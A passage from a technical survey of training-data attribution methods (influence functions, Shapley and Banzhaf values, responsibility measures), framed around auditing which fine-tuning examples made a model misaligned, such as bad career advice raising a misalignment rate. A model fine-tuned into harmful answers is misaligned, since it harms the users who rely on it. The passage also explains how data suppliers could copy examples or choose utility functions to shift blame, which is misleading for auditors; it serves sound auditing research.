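Suppose the five copies have the label 1, and the rest of the data would lead the model to predict 0 at the same point. The prediction with all the data is a weighted average of the two, and the copies have a weight of ch = 0.95, so the model predicts 0.95. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.012, to 0.938, because the other four still dominate it. Removing all five lowers it by 0.95, which is 81 times as much before rounding. This ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1 and the copies come to determine the prediction almost entirely.

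The influence score understates the copies' combined effect even more than the exact leave-one-out effect does. For the prediction at this point, it equals the leverage times the gap between label and prediction, or 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.0095. The five scores add up to 0.0475, so an investigator who trusts the sum expects a prediction of about 0.90 after deleting all the copies, when it would actually be 0.

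*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) addresses the part of this error that concerns single examples. It recomputes the curvature without the example being scored, which gives the exact leave-one-out effect in linear regression. On five data sets of images, text and sound, the rescaled scores predicted the effect of removing up to 5 per cent of the data much better than ordinary influence functions did. But the method still adds up the scores for a group, and the proof of its accuracy assumes that different examples overlap very little. With the five copies, the rescaled scores add up to only 0.059.

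### When the sum is too small and when it is too large

Whether a sum understates or overstates the group effect depends on how the examples interact and on whether the investigator removes or adds them. If the examples can replace one another, the sum understates the effect of removing them, as with the five copies. It overstates the effect of adding them, because the first example already provides most of what the others would. Adding five more 1s to the ten numbers raises the average by 0.167, whereas summing the scores gives 0.25.

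The signs reverse under joint causation, where examples produce the behaviour only together. Their single removal effects add up to more than the total effect. Adding one such example to a model trained on none of them does nothing, although adding all of them produces the behaviour.

| Change | Examples can replace one another | Examples work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the group | Sum too small | Sum too large |
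| Adding the group | Sum too large | Sum too small |

The threshold case, where any five of the ten examples are enough to produce the behaviour, contains both kinds of interaction. If four are already present, adding any one of the other six produces the behaviour, so the six single effects add up to 6, but the true effect of adding all six is 1. If none are present, adding any one does nothing, so the ten single effects add up to 0, but the true effect of adding all ten is 1.

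The first column seems to be more common on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on five data sets and removed 1,700 groups from each, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the examples. Most groups were deliberately made of similar examples. The summed scores were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This is good evidence that a sum can help an investigator decide which large groups to examine first, but it is no guarantee. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the summed score and a far more accurate estimate had opposite signs. The ranking could fail even when each removed group consisted only of copies of a single point, because many similar points remained in the data for some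 groups and few for others.

### Correcting for pairs

Heo and colleagues add a correction for interactions within a group. They estimate the parameter shift in the usual way, as a sum over the group's members, but they take account of the curvature of the behaviour measure f as well as its slope. Write Δ for the summed shift and H_f for the Hessian of f. The estimated change in the behaviour becomes

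∇f(θ*) · Δ + ½ Δ · H_fΔ.

Because Δ is a sum, the second term expands into one contribution for every pair of examples. When f curves upward, as a loss usually does near a trained model, a pair's contribution is positive if the two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and negative if they shift them in opposite directions. In a classifier, two similar images usually contribute positively if they have the same label and negatively if their labels differ.

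Reversing the shift, from removing the group to adding it, reverses the sign of the first term but not the second. When the loss curves upward, the second term therefore always raises the predicted loss. The plain sum omits this term, so it understates an increase in loss, for example from removing helpful examples, and overstates a decrease, for example from removing harmful ones. Koh and colleagues saw the same asymmetry. Their sums understated changes in test loss only when the loss went up.

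Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of data set and model, ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. They formed groups of very similar examples, retrained without each group, and compared how the true and estimated effects ranked the groups. Their method gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases and improved on plain influence scores by as much as 0.67. They then used it to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, taking 13,534 examples from about 270,000 for each of seven tasks. The average result was 66.9, against 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest plain scores. In a smaller experiment, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which explains how a set of individually useful examples can be worse than a random one.

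These results strongly support using the correction in data selection, but it does not solve the problem of the five copies. If the behaviour is the prediction itself, f has no curvature in linear regression and the correction is zero. If the behaviour is half the squared error on a test example identical to the copies, the predicted increase in loss from removing them is 0.0024 with the plain sum and 0.0035 with the correction, while the true increase is 0.499. Almost all of the error comes from the parameter shift, which the method still computes as a sum.

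A better estimate of the shift has to recompute the curvature without the whole group. In linear regression this gives the exact answer, but it requires a new inverse for every group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by dividing a group into clusters and adjusting how far the parameters move in each cluster's direction. In their tests the adjusted estimates were more accurate than sums of single scores, but they measured accuracy against the penalised adjustment that Grosse and colleagues describe, not against full retraining. The method also requires someone to specify which group to remove.

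### Near-copies and self-influence

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much near-copies weaken an example's effect in a real language model. They trained 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, the original and four near-copies with one token of the answer replaced at random. They measured each record's self-influence, which is how much lower the loss on that record was in models trained on it than in models trained without it.

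Self-influence averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-copies. But the models reproduced answers far more closely for the records with near-copies, with an average BLEU score of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. A privacy auditor who looked only at self-influence would have wrongly judged the unique records to be at greater risk.

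The regression example follows the same pattern. With five copies, the model predicts 0.95, and removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.012. With only one copy, the model would predict 0.79, and removing that copy would lower the prediction by 0.79. Adding copies therefore raises the prediction but reduces the effect of removing any one of them.

Meeus and colleagues found a sign of redundancy in the full list of influences on a record. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, compared with 1.3 times for a record with near-copies. A similar check on a set of 20,000 photographs found near-copies that were already in the set. The check works when the substitutes for an example are in the list and have visible effects. If there are hundreds of substitutes, each effect may be too small to distinguish from noise.

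### Measuring from a baseline

Yang and colleagues address redundancy with a method called Integrated Influence. It compares the real training set with a baseline data set that has the same inputs but different labels, instead of deleting examples. To make the baseline, they briefly train the model to do worse on the test example, then use the altered model's predictions as the new labels. They then move all the labels back to their real values in small steps and add up each example's influence along the way. Apart from the error caused by using a limited number of steps, the contributions add up to the whole difference in test loss between the baseline model and the real one.

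This also avoids a weakness of the ordinary influence score. If the model fits a training example perfectly, the example's loss gradient is zero and so is its score, however much the model learned from it. Along the path from the baseline, that example's label changes, and the method measures how the model responds.

Suppose a simple baseline of this kind changes the labels of the five copies from 1 to 0 and leaves the other data alone. Moving the labels back to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.95, and each copy gets a score of 0.19. These scores add up to exactly the effect of removing all five. But each score measures the effect of relabelling one copy as 0, which is larger than the 0.012 effect of deleting it because a copy with the wrong label pushes the prediction towards 0. A different baseline would also give different scores, so anyone reporting them has to report the baseline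 too.

The experimental support is modest. Yang and colleagues trained models on thousands of random subsets and checked how well the scores predicted the order of the resulting losses. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was low for both their method (0.16) and influence functions (0.10). The advantage was clearer in linear regression with noisy training labels and clean test labels, where the correlations were 0.77 and 0.42.

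### Influence functions and four axioms

Symmetry is one of four properties that economists who study fair division often require of a method for sharing credit. It requires interchangeable examples to get equal scores. Influence functions satisfy it for exact copies, which have identical gradients. But two differently worded examples may have different gradients and different scores, even if retraining with either one would produce the same behaviour.

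Linearity means that a training example's score for the sum of two behaviours is the sum of its scores for each. This always holds, because the behaviour enters the formula only through its gradient. The behaviour must therefore have a usable gradient. A yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer is harmful does not have one, so an investigator has to substitute a smoother measure, such as the probability of a particular harmful answer.

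Under the null player axiom, an example that never makes a difference gets a score of zero. If adding or removing an example never changes the trained parameters, its gradient at the minimum is zero, so influence functions also give it a score of zero. They can give a nonzero score to an example that changes the parameters but never the behaviour, since a straight-line estimate may predict a change that does not occur. More importantly for redundancy, the axiom doesn't imply that an example with a score of zero never makes a difference. Each of the ten examples in the threshold case makes a difference when exactly four others are present.

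Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total effect of the data, and influence functions don't satisfy it. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the training examples cancel, so their scores add up to zero whatever the behaviour is. In the model that guesses an average, each 1 gets 0.05 and each 0 gets −0.05. Taken literally, a sum of zero would mean that deleting the entire training set changes nothing. Large models are not trained all the way to a minimum, so their scores need not cancel exactly, but there is still no guarantee that they add up to the behaviour. Integrated Influence satisfies efficiency by design, with the total measured from its baseline.

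### What a near-zero score shows

If the approximations are good, a near-zero score shows that slightly changing one example's weight, with everything else held fixed, would hardly change the behaviour. This is useful for planning small adjustments to a data set. The score does not show that the example played no part in producing the behaviour, or that removing a group that contains it would have no effect.

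We would also expect most examples in a large corpus to score near zero. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, reports that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output. Even so, the influence of any single text was much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence. The output still came from training, so small individual scores are weak evidence of how much the data contributed together.

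A near-zero score for a whole group is ambiguous in a different way. As Choi and colleagues note, it can mean that every member has a weak effect, or that some members strongly promote the behaviour and others strongly suppress it. In the second case, removing only the examples that promote it could change the behaviour a great deal. An investigator can check for such cancellation by looking at how widely the individual scores vary, but this does not detect redundancy, since five identical copies have identical scores.

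Even a single example can have a near-zero score and a large leave-one-out effect. Suppose a regression model has one example with the label 1 and a leverage of 0.99, and would otherwise predict 0 at that point. The model predicts 0.99, leaving a gap of 0.01, so the influence score is 0.0099. Deleting the example lowers the prediction by 0.99. Each of the five copies has almost the same score, 0.0095, but deleting one lowers the prediction by 0.012. Retraining without the single example would therefore reveal its effect, but to reveal the combined effect of the copies, an investigator would have to know about all five and remove them together.

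## The Shapley value and its axioms under redundancy

The Shapley value can give credit to redundant examples even if the investigator does not know which ones are copies. It averages what an example adds to every subset of the other examples, and some of those subsets contain none of its copies. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most prominent rule for valuing data in machine learning and attributes this to its axioms.

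### From random orders to a formula

Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. The change in the behaviour when example z arrives is its marginal contribution in that order. Its Shapley value φ(z) is the average of this change over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of examples that arrive before z gives

φ(z) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with z) − v(S) ].

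The sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, |S| is the number of examples in S, and n is the number in the whole training set. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before z.

This is the same as averaging the marginal contributions within each subset size and then averaging over the sizes, each of which gets a weight of 1/n. Other weights on the sizes give other semivalues. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight instead:

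β(z) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with z) − v(S) ].

Most subsets contain about half of the other examples, so the Banzhaf value mainly measures what z adds to a half-sized training set. The leave-one-out effect measures only what z adds to the full set of other examples.

Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, prove that the Banzhaf value of an example z is also the difference between the average behaviour with z and without z when a fair coin toss decides whether to include each of the other examples. The self-influence that Meeus and colleagues measured is close to this value, since they trained each of their 1,000 models on a random half of the records.

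Because the Shapley value weights all subset sizes equally, when there is a lot of data it can depend heavily on what a source would do in training sets much smaller than the real one. Tamine and colleagues analyse behaviours that vary smoothly with the make-up of the training data. For these behaviours, adding one source to k others has an effect roughly proportional to 1/k, so small subsets dominate the average. With 1,000 sources, about half of the main term in their approximation comes from subsets of 24 or fewer other sources.

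Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires v(S) for every subset. For ten examples that means 1,024 training runs, and for the 5,900 pieces of bad career advice the number of runs has 1,777 digits. In practice, investigators estimate the average from a sample of orders or subsets.

### What each axiom assumes about training examples

**Efficiency** requires the scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. In an audit of fine-tuning, v(∅) is the model's behaviour before fine-tuning, so the scores divide up only what the fine-tuning changed. If the bad career advice raised the misalignment rate from 0 to 45 per cent, the 5,900 scores would average 0.0076 percentage points. The axiom assumes that the whole effect can be divided among individual examples. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, mention the philosopher Cooper, who would probably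 reject this assumption. He compared group responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite share.

**Symmetry** requires equal scores for two examples if swapping one for the other never changes v(S). It assumes that v captures everything relevant about an example. Who wrote it, when the model saw it and whether someone copied it from another example make no difference to the score.

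Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, point out that Shapley's original axiom was slightly stronger. Suppose examples 1 and 2 together are enough for a behaviour, and so are examples 3 and 4 together. Examples 1 and 3 are not interchangeable, because example 2 forms a sufficient pair with 1 but not with 3. The original axiom still requires 1 and 3 to have equal scores, because swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 leaves the set of sufficient pairs unchanged. Bienvenu and colleagues show that either version, with the other three axioms, leads to the Shapley value.

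The **null player** axiom gives a score of zero to an example that never changes v(S). How many examples qualify depends on how finely the investigator measures the behaviour.

Suppose a behaviour is either present or absent, and adding examples never removes it. An example's Shapley value is then positive exactly when the example belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The Shapley value therefore identifies the same causes as the NESS test, and also assigns each one a number. The two can disagree if some examples suppress the behaviour, because one example may then promote it in some subsets and suppress it in others, and these contributions can cancel to zero.

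**Linearity** means that the scores for separate behaviours add up, which suits rates and averages. The misalignment rate over 44 questions is the average of the rates on each question, so an example's score for the overall rate is the average of its scores for the questions. But "at least one of the 44 answers is harmful" is not a sum of 44 yes-or-no behaviours, so linearity does not relate an example's score for it to the example's scores for the individual answers.

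### How the axioms determine the scores

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with joint causation, where a behaviour appears only when every member of a group of m examples is present. Examples outside the group score zero by the null player axiom, members score equally by symmetry, and the scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/m.

Every other v(S) can be built by adding and subtracting behaviours that each need every example in some group, and by linearity its scores are the same combination of theirs. Suppose either of two examples is enough to cause a behaviour. Its v(S) is the sum of a behaviour that needs only example 1 and a behaviour that needs only example 2, minus a behaviour that needs both. Without the subtraction, the total would be 2 instead of 1 when both examples are present. Example 1 gets 1 from the first behaviour,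 0 from the second and −½ from the subtracted one, so its score is ½.

The Shapley value thus treats overdetermination as a combination of joint causes. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom are enough to give the two interchangeable examples ½ each. Linearity is needed when redundant examples differ in the effect each has alone.

### When one, five or ten of the ten examples are needed

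In the threshold case, adding an example changes the behaviour only if exactly k − 1 of the others are already present. In a random order, the kth example therefore gets all the credit. Each of the n examples is equally likely to be kth, so every Shapley value is 1/n, whatever k is.

Here an example's Banzhaf value is the fraction of subsets of the other n − 1 examples that have exactly k − 1 members. This equals C(n − 1, k − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

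Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. In the election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. In the threshold case, an investigator has to remove n − k other examples to make one example decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(n − k + 1).

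The table gives the score of each example when n = 10.

| Examples needed (k) | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.246 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

The Shapley value is the same in every row, so an auditor cannot use it to tell overdetermination from joint causation. To stop the behaviour, the auditor has to remove all ten examples if any one is enough to cause it, but only one if all ten are needed.

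The Banzhaf value also gives the same scores whether any one of the ten examples is enough to produce the behaviour or all ten are needed. Like the Shapley value, it is an average that treats adding and removing examples alike, since the effect of adding z to S is also the effect of removing z and leaving S. Both values therefore give the same scores whether v measures how much of the behaviour a set produces or how much disappears when the set is removed. Switching between these measures turns one case into the other, because all ten examples must be removed to end the behaviour if any one is enough to produce it, while removing any one ends it if all ten are needed.

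The degree of responsibility does distinguish them. In the threshold case, an example's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal set that contains it, and that size is ten, six or one. But the scores are not shares of a fixed total, since the ten scores add up to 1, 1.67 or 10 respectively.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over what someone believed or should have believed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. A score of one tenth may therefore mean that ten examples each suffice, or that one example caused the behaviour alone and nobody knows which, so an audit report has to state which meaning applies.

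Graded scores can soften the abrupt change that weak examples caused under the yes-or-no tests. With ten examples of strength 1, one of strength ½ and a required total of 5, the weak example's Shapley value is 0. Adding a second weak example raises it to only 0.038 and lowers each strong example's value from 0.100 to 0.092. The first weak example's degree of responsibility still jumps, from 0 to 1/7, which is then the score of all twelve examples.

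### When one example is enough alone and two others are enough together

Suppose example 3 is enough by itself to produce a behaviour, and so are examples 1 and 2 together. The three examples can be added in six orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, example 2 starts the behaviour by completing the pair, and in the order 2, 1, 3, example 1 does. In the other four orders, example 3 starts it.

In the Banzhaf calculation, example 1 makes a difference to one of the four subsets of the other examples, the one containing only example 2. Example 3 makes a difference to three of its four subsets, all except the one containing both 1 and 2. Each example has a degree of responsibility of ½, because removing one suitable other example makes it decisive.

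| Measure | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Equal scores are hard to defend here, since example 3 can do alone what the others can only do together. Livshits and colleagues make this criticism using a database of links between places and a query that asks whether any route leads from a to b. One link goes directly from a to b, and the others form a route of two links and a route of three. All six links have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but the Banzhaf value is 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link in the two-link route and 0.09 for each link in the three-link route.

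The ranking of the three examples is more trustworthy than the ratios between their scores. The Shapley value gives example 3 four times as much as example 1, while the Banzhaf value gives it three times as much. Any semivalue with positive weights gives it more than twice as much, but the exact ratio depends on how much weight the investigator puts on the empty set, and nothing about the trained model determines that weight.

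The ranking also happens to be useful for removal. The minimal removal sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so ending the behaviour requires removing example 3. These sets cannot be read directly from the scores, and an investigator who saw only 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 would not know that removing example 3 alone changes nothing.

### Copying an example to gain credit

Suppose two sources supply one example each, and either example is enough for some useful behaviour. Each source gets a Shapley value of ½. If one source submits its example three times, each of the four interchangeable examples gets ¼, so that source gets ¾ of the total without contributing anything new.

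*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) identifies which semivalues allow this. It assumes that a copy adds nothing once the original is present, and that returns diminish, so an example adds no more to a larger set than to any smaller set inside it. When a source copies its example, its total is a weighted average of the example's original contributions to subsets of each size, but with new weights. Because an example contributes most to small subsets, copying increases the source's total if it moves weight towards them.

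They prove that a semivalue resists copying if and only if, for every p, no number of copies increases the total weight on subsets with at most p members. The Shapley value fails this test. With three players, its weights on subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ before copying and ½, ⅓ and ⅙ after one copy. The Banzhaf weights stay at ¼, ½ and ¼ after one copy and shrink with further copies. The leave-one-out effect also resists copying, because a copied example has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

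The next table shows what happens as source A makes more copies while source B still supplies one example.

| Examples from A | Shapley, A | Shapley, B | Banzhaf, A | Banzhaf, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

As the number of copies grows, A's Shapley total approaches the behaviour its example would produce alone, which is 1 here, and its Banzhaf total approaches 0.

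The theorem protects B less than it seems to. B's Banzhaf value falls too, and after A triples its example, A's total is still three times B's. If a buyer divides a fixed budget in proportion to the Banzhaf values, A gets ¾ of the money, as with the Shapley value. Any rule that gives identical examples equal scores has this problem, unless the buyer pays out the scores without rescaling them.

Resistance to copying can be a fault when the behaviour is harmful, because a source can then avoid blame by lowering its score. If it submitted a harmful text ten times instead of once, its total Banzhaf value would fall from 0.5 to about 0.01, although the behaviour would be no less likely. Its total Shapley value would rise with every copy. Scoring all of a supplier's examples as one unit would remove the incentive to add copies, whether to gain credit or to avoid blame.

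Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small subsets. Under it, A's total would fall from ½ to ¼ after tripling. It keeps symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom but gives up efficiency, so the scores may add up to less than the whole effect.

Both assumptions of the theorem can fail in training. Under joint causation there are no diminishing returns. If the behaviour needs one example from each source, duplicating A's example lowers A's total Shapley value from ½ to ⅓. The Shapley value credits whichever example completes the pair in a random ordering, and with two copies of A's example, B's is more likely to come after at least one of them. A copy may also add something when the original is already present. Meeus and colleagues found that models reproduced answers more closely when the training data contained near-copies. Han and colleagues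 show that if each slightly edited copy adds at most a small amount ε when another version is present, the source can gain at most ε times the number of versions by making such copies.

### Dropping symmetry

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, attribute this kind of problem to the symmetry axiom. They imagine a company that packages other people's data for sale. If the company adds an exact copy of the whole data set and claims the copy as its own work, the Shapley value gives the company half the credit.

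Their remedy divides the data into ordered classes, such as original examples followed by modified copies. It averages marginal contributions only over orders that place every member of an earlier class before every member of a later one. The scores in each class then add up to the improvement from adding that class to all the earlier ones. If the two extra copies from source A go into a later class, they get 0, and the two originals keep ½ each.

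This works well when someone knows which examples are the originals. In a web corpus that is often unclear, and the result depends heavily on the classes. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using the order in which data arrived. Suppose any five of ten examples are enough, and four arrived in January and six in February. The January examples get 0 because four are not enough, and each February example gets ⅙. If just one of the February examples had arrived in January instead, the five January examples would get ⅕ each and the remaining February examples would get 0.

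The reversal follows from the axiom that replaces symmetry. When two examples contribute only together, the axiom gives all the credit to the one in the later class. This is a sensible way to pay for additions to an existing data set according to how much they improved it. It is a poor guide to what caused a behaviour, since the February examples would have had no effect without the four from January.

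### Shapley shares as blame

Friedenberg and Halpern argue for using the Shapley value to divide blame among people. In one of their examples, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of the men overfish. Each man expects at least 10 others to overfish no matter what he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. If blame depends only on what each man could have changed alone, each has almost none, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

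Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assign blame to groups. A group's blame depends on how much it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and is lower the harder it would have been to coordinate. If no two fishermen speak the same language, even the whole group has little blame.

They require the division of the group's blame to satisfy efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a person adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in a second, that person gets at least as much blame in the first situation as in the second. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies these three axioms. If the fishermen could have coordinated at no cost and would all have overfished otherwise, each gets 1/100 of the blame.

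Young's axioms are a better foundation for blame than Shapley's, because they do not require adding up separate outcomes. Efficiency remains the weak point, because in some legal cases the injured person can recover the full damages from any one defendant. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that courts consider more than blame when they set penalties, and that blame may still matter when the defendants later divide the damages among themselves.

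The argument is also hard to transfer from people to training examples. In another of their cases, five members of a seven-person committee vote down a good bill. Two of the five have the same beliefs about what could have changed the result, but one has a degree of blame of 0.073 and the other 0.120, because the second had less to lose by changing her vote. Training examples have no beliefs and nothing to lose, and v(S) contains no information about the people who wrote or selected them. A Shapley value from retraining only divides an effect, so an argument about blame needs further facts about those people.

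Preemption also shows that effect and blame can differ. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of ½ and Billy 0, using a causal model that records whose rock hit. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) use the Shapley value in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* and hold the two equally responsible. They compare Suzy and Billy to two assassins who shoot the same person at once without knowing about each other, where it seems morally unimportant which bullet arrived first.

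The utility function v(S) has the same value whichever person throws, because either throw breaks the bottle. The two throws are therefore interchangeable, and symmetry gives each a score of ½. The same would happen with two training examples if the model learned something from the earlier one and nothing more from the later one. Equal scores may be fair to the two people who supplied the examples, but they do not describe how this particular model learned. Methods that follow a single training run, such as In-Run Data Shapley, can score the two examples differently.

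### Whether the axioms apply to yes-or-no behaviours

Bienvenu and colleagues question whether Shapley's theorem justifies using his value for yes-or-no outcomes. They study how much each fact in a database contributes to a positive answer to a query. As in the threshold case, v(S) is 1 if the facts in S are enough for a positive answer and 0 otherwise.

Their main objection is to linearity. Adding the functions for two yes-or-no queries gives 2 when both answers are yes. No yes-or-no query can have that value, so the sum does not represent a query and the axiom has no meaning for responsibility. This affects the derivation for two sufficient examples, which added two behaviours and then subtracted a third to correct the total, because no model could have a behaviour with the intermediate value of 2.

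A substitute, the transfer axiom, combines conditions with "or" and "and" instead of adding them. It requires an example's scores for "A or B" and "A and B" to have the same sum as its separate scores for A and B. Let A be the condition that example 3 is present, and B the condition that examples 1 and 2 both are. Example 3 scores 1 for A, 0 for B and ⅓ for "A and B", so its score for "A or B" must be ⅔, as before. With this axiom, the Shapley value is again the only rule for yes-or-no outcomes. Bienvenu and colleagues do not find the axiom obviously desirable, and it is hard to think of an argument for it that starts from causation or responsibility.

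They also doubt efficiency, because it fixes the total at 1 however many ways there are to produce the outcome, so any new relevant fact changes the scores of all the others. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, describe a similar difficulty in selling data. If one example is enough to cause a behaviour, an example with one substitute in the seller's data set is worth ½ there, but only 1/101 to a buyer who already has 100 substitutes. They propose averaging an example's Shapley value over many data sets drawn from the same distribution. This gives a more stable price, but an auditor wants to know about the one corpus that trained the model.

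Even the ranking of two facts can depend on facts that seem unrelated to them. In one of Bienvenu and colleagues' cases, the first fact belongs to two minimal sufficient sets of three facts each, and the second belongs to one set of three and one of four. The second fact scores higher, although its larger set might suggest a lower score, because sufficient sets that contain neither fact overlap only with the first fact's sets. Removing two other facts, which share no minimal sufficient set with the first or the second, would reverse the ranking.

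These objections show only that the axioms fail to single out the Shapley value for yes-or-no behaviours, not that it is wrong for them. The objections are much weaker for a numerical behaviour such as a misalignment rate, where sums and totals have a clear meaning. An auditor who has a rate can avoid much of the problem by not converting it into "misaligned" or "not misaligned".

Bienvenu and colleagues propose an alternative, which scores a fact by adding up the weights of all the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, where a set's weight depends on its size. Suppose a set's weight is 1 divided by its size. With ten interchangeable examples, each scores 1 if one is enough, 25.2 if five are needed and 0.1 if all ten are needed. Unlike the Shapley values in the table, these scores differ across the three cases. When example 3 is enough alone and examples 1 and 2 are enough together, example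 3 scores 1 and the others ½ each.

Bienvenu and colleagues prove that each of their measures is itself a Shapley value, for a different v. With the weights used here, v(S) is the number of minimal sufficient sets inside S instead of 1 or 0. So someone who accepts all four axioms still has to choose what v should measure. The new measure also requires the investigator to find or count the minimal sufficient sets. There are 252 of them when any five of ten examples are enough, and about 2.6 × 10²³ when any ten of 1,000 are.

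## How the training run and the utility function change the scores

Every Shapley or Banzhaf value depends on the utility function v(S), the measured behaviour of a model trained on the subset S. To calculate v(S), an investigator must choose how to train on each subset and how to measure the result, and v(S) also varies by chance between training runs. Redundancy makes the scores sensitive to these choices and to chance. When removing any one example from the full data changes nothing, an example can get credit only from its effect in other subsets or from the point in training when the model happened to see it.

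### Choices that leave the trained model unchanged

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that a learning task determines how to train on the full data set but not how to train on a handful of examples. For example, in a regression with 1,000 records and 100 input variables, the usual method has no unique answer for subsets of fewer than 100 records. An analyst could add a penalty that makes the answer unique for these subsets, or treat them as if no training had happened. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model trained on all 1,000 records. One software package for data valuation ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task.

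This choice can erase the difference between the scores of a strong cause and a weak one. Suppose again that example 3 produces a behaviour alone, and that examples 1 and 2 produce it only together. Their Shapley values are 2/3 for example 3 and 1/6 each for examples 1 and 2. If the analyst decides that a single example is too little to train on, example 3 alone no longer counts as producing the behaviour. Every pair still produces it, so the three examples become interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Banzhaf values change from 3/4 for example 3 and 1/4 each for examples 1 and 2 to 1/2 for all three.

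The scale of the error measure also affects how redundant two lessons look. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they can give different shares of the credit to each training example. For example, a training set might contain two copies of one lesson and a single example of another. Suppose the mean squared error is 16 with neither lesson, 4 with only one and 0 with both. Each lesson lowers the error by 12 alone but by only 4 after the other, so the two look partly redundant. The single example gets 42 per cent of the credit and each copy gets 29 per cent. After taking square roots, the errors are 4, 2 and 0. Each lesson now lowers the error by 2 whether or not the other is present, and the single example gets 50 per cent of the credit.

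Diehl and Wilson measured such shifts on five data sets. In one experiment they varied the size below which a subset counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the data, and rescaled the Shapley values to average one. On a credit data set, the median example's value differed by about 5 between the least and most favourable thresholds, and some values differed by as much as 15. The changes in ranking mattered less for filtering. If an analyst dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of the data, between 2 and 5 per cent of the examples would be dropped under some utility functions and kept under others.

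Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit this freedom. They can try many thresholds with little extra computation, because the same trained models serve for every threshold. They can also choose how heavily to penalise false alarms compared with missed cases. A group's total score changes linearly with that penalty, so the best penalty for the group is always at one end of the permitted range. A supplier of harmful text could search in the same way for a defensible utility function that lowers its share of the blame. Fixing the utility function before anyone calculates a score would prevent this, and reporting scores under several reasonable alternatives would show how much they depend on the choice.

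The leave-one-out effect is less sensitive to these choices, because it never uses small subsets and rescaling the measure cannot change its ranking. But in the threshold case this stability doesn't help, because the effect is zero for every example. The Banzhaf value gives tiny subsets so little weight that its rankings barely changed with the threshold, although they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two choices.

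### Two copies in one training run

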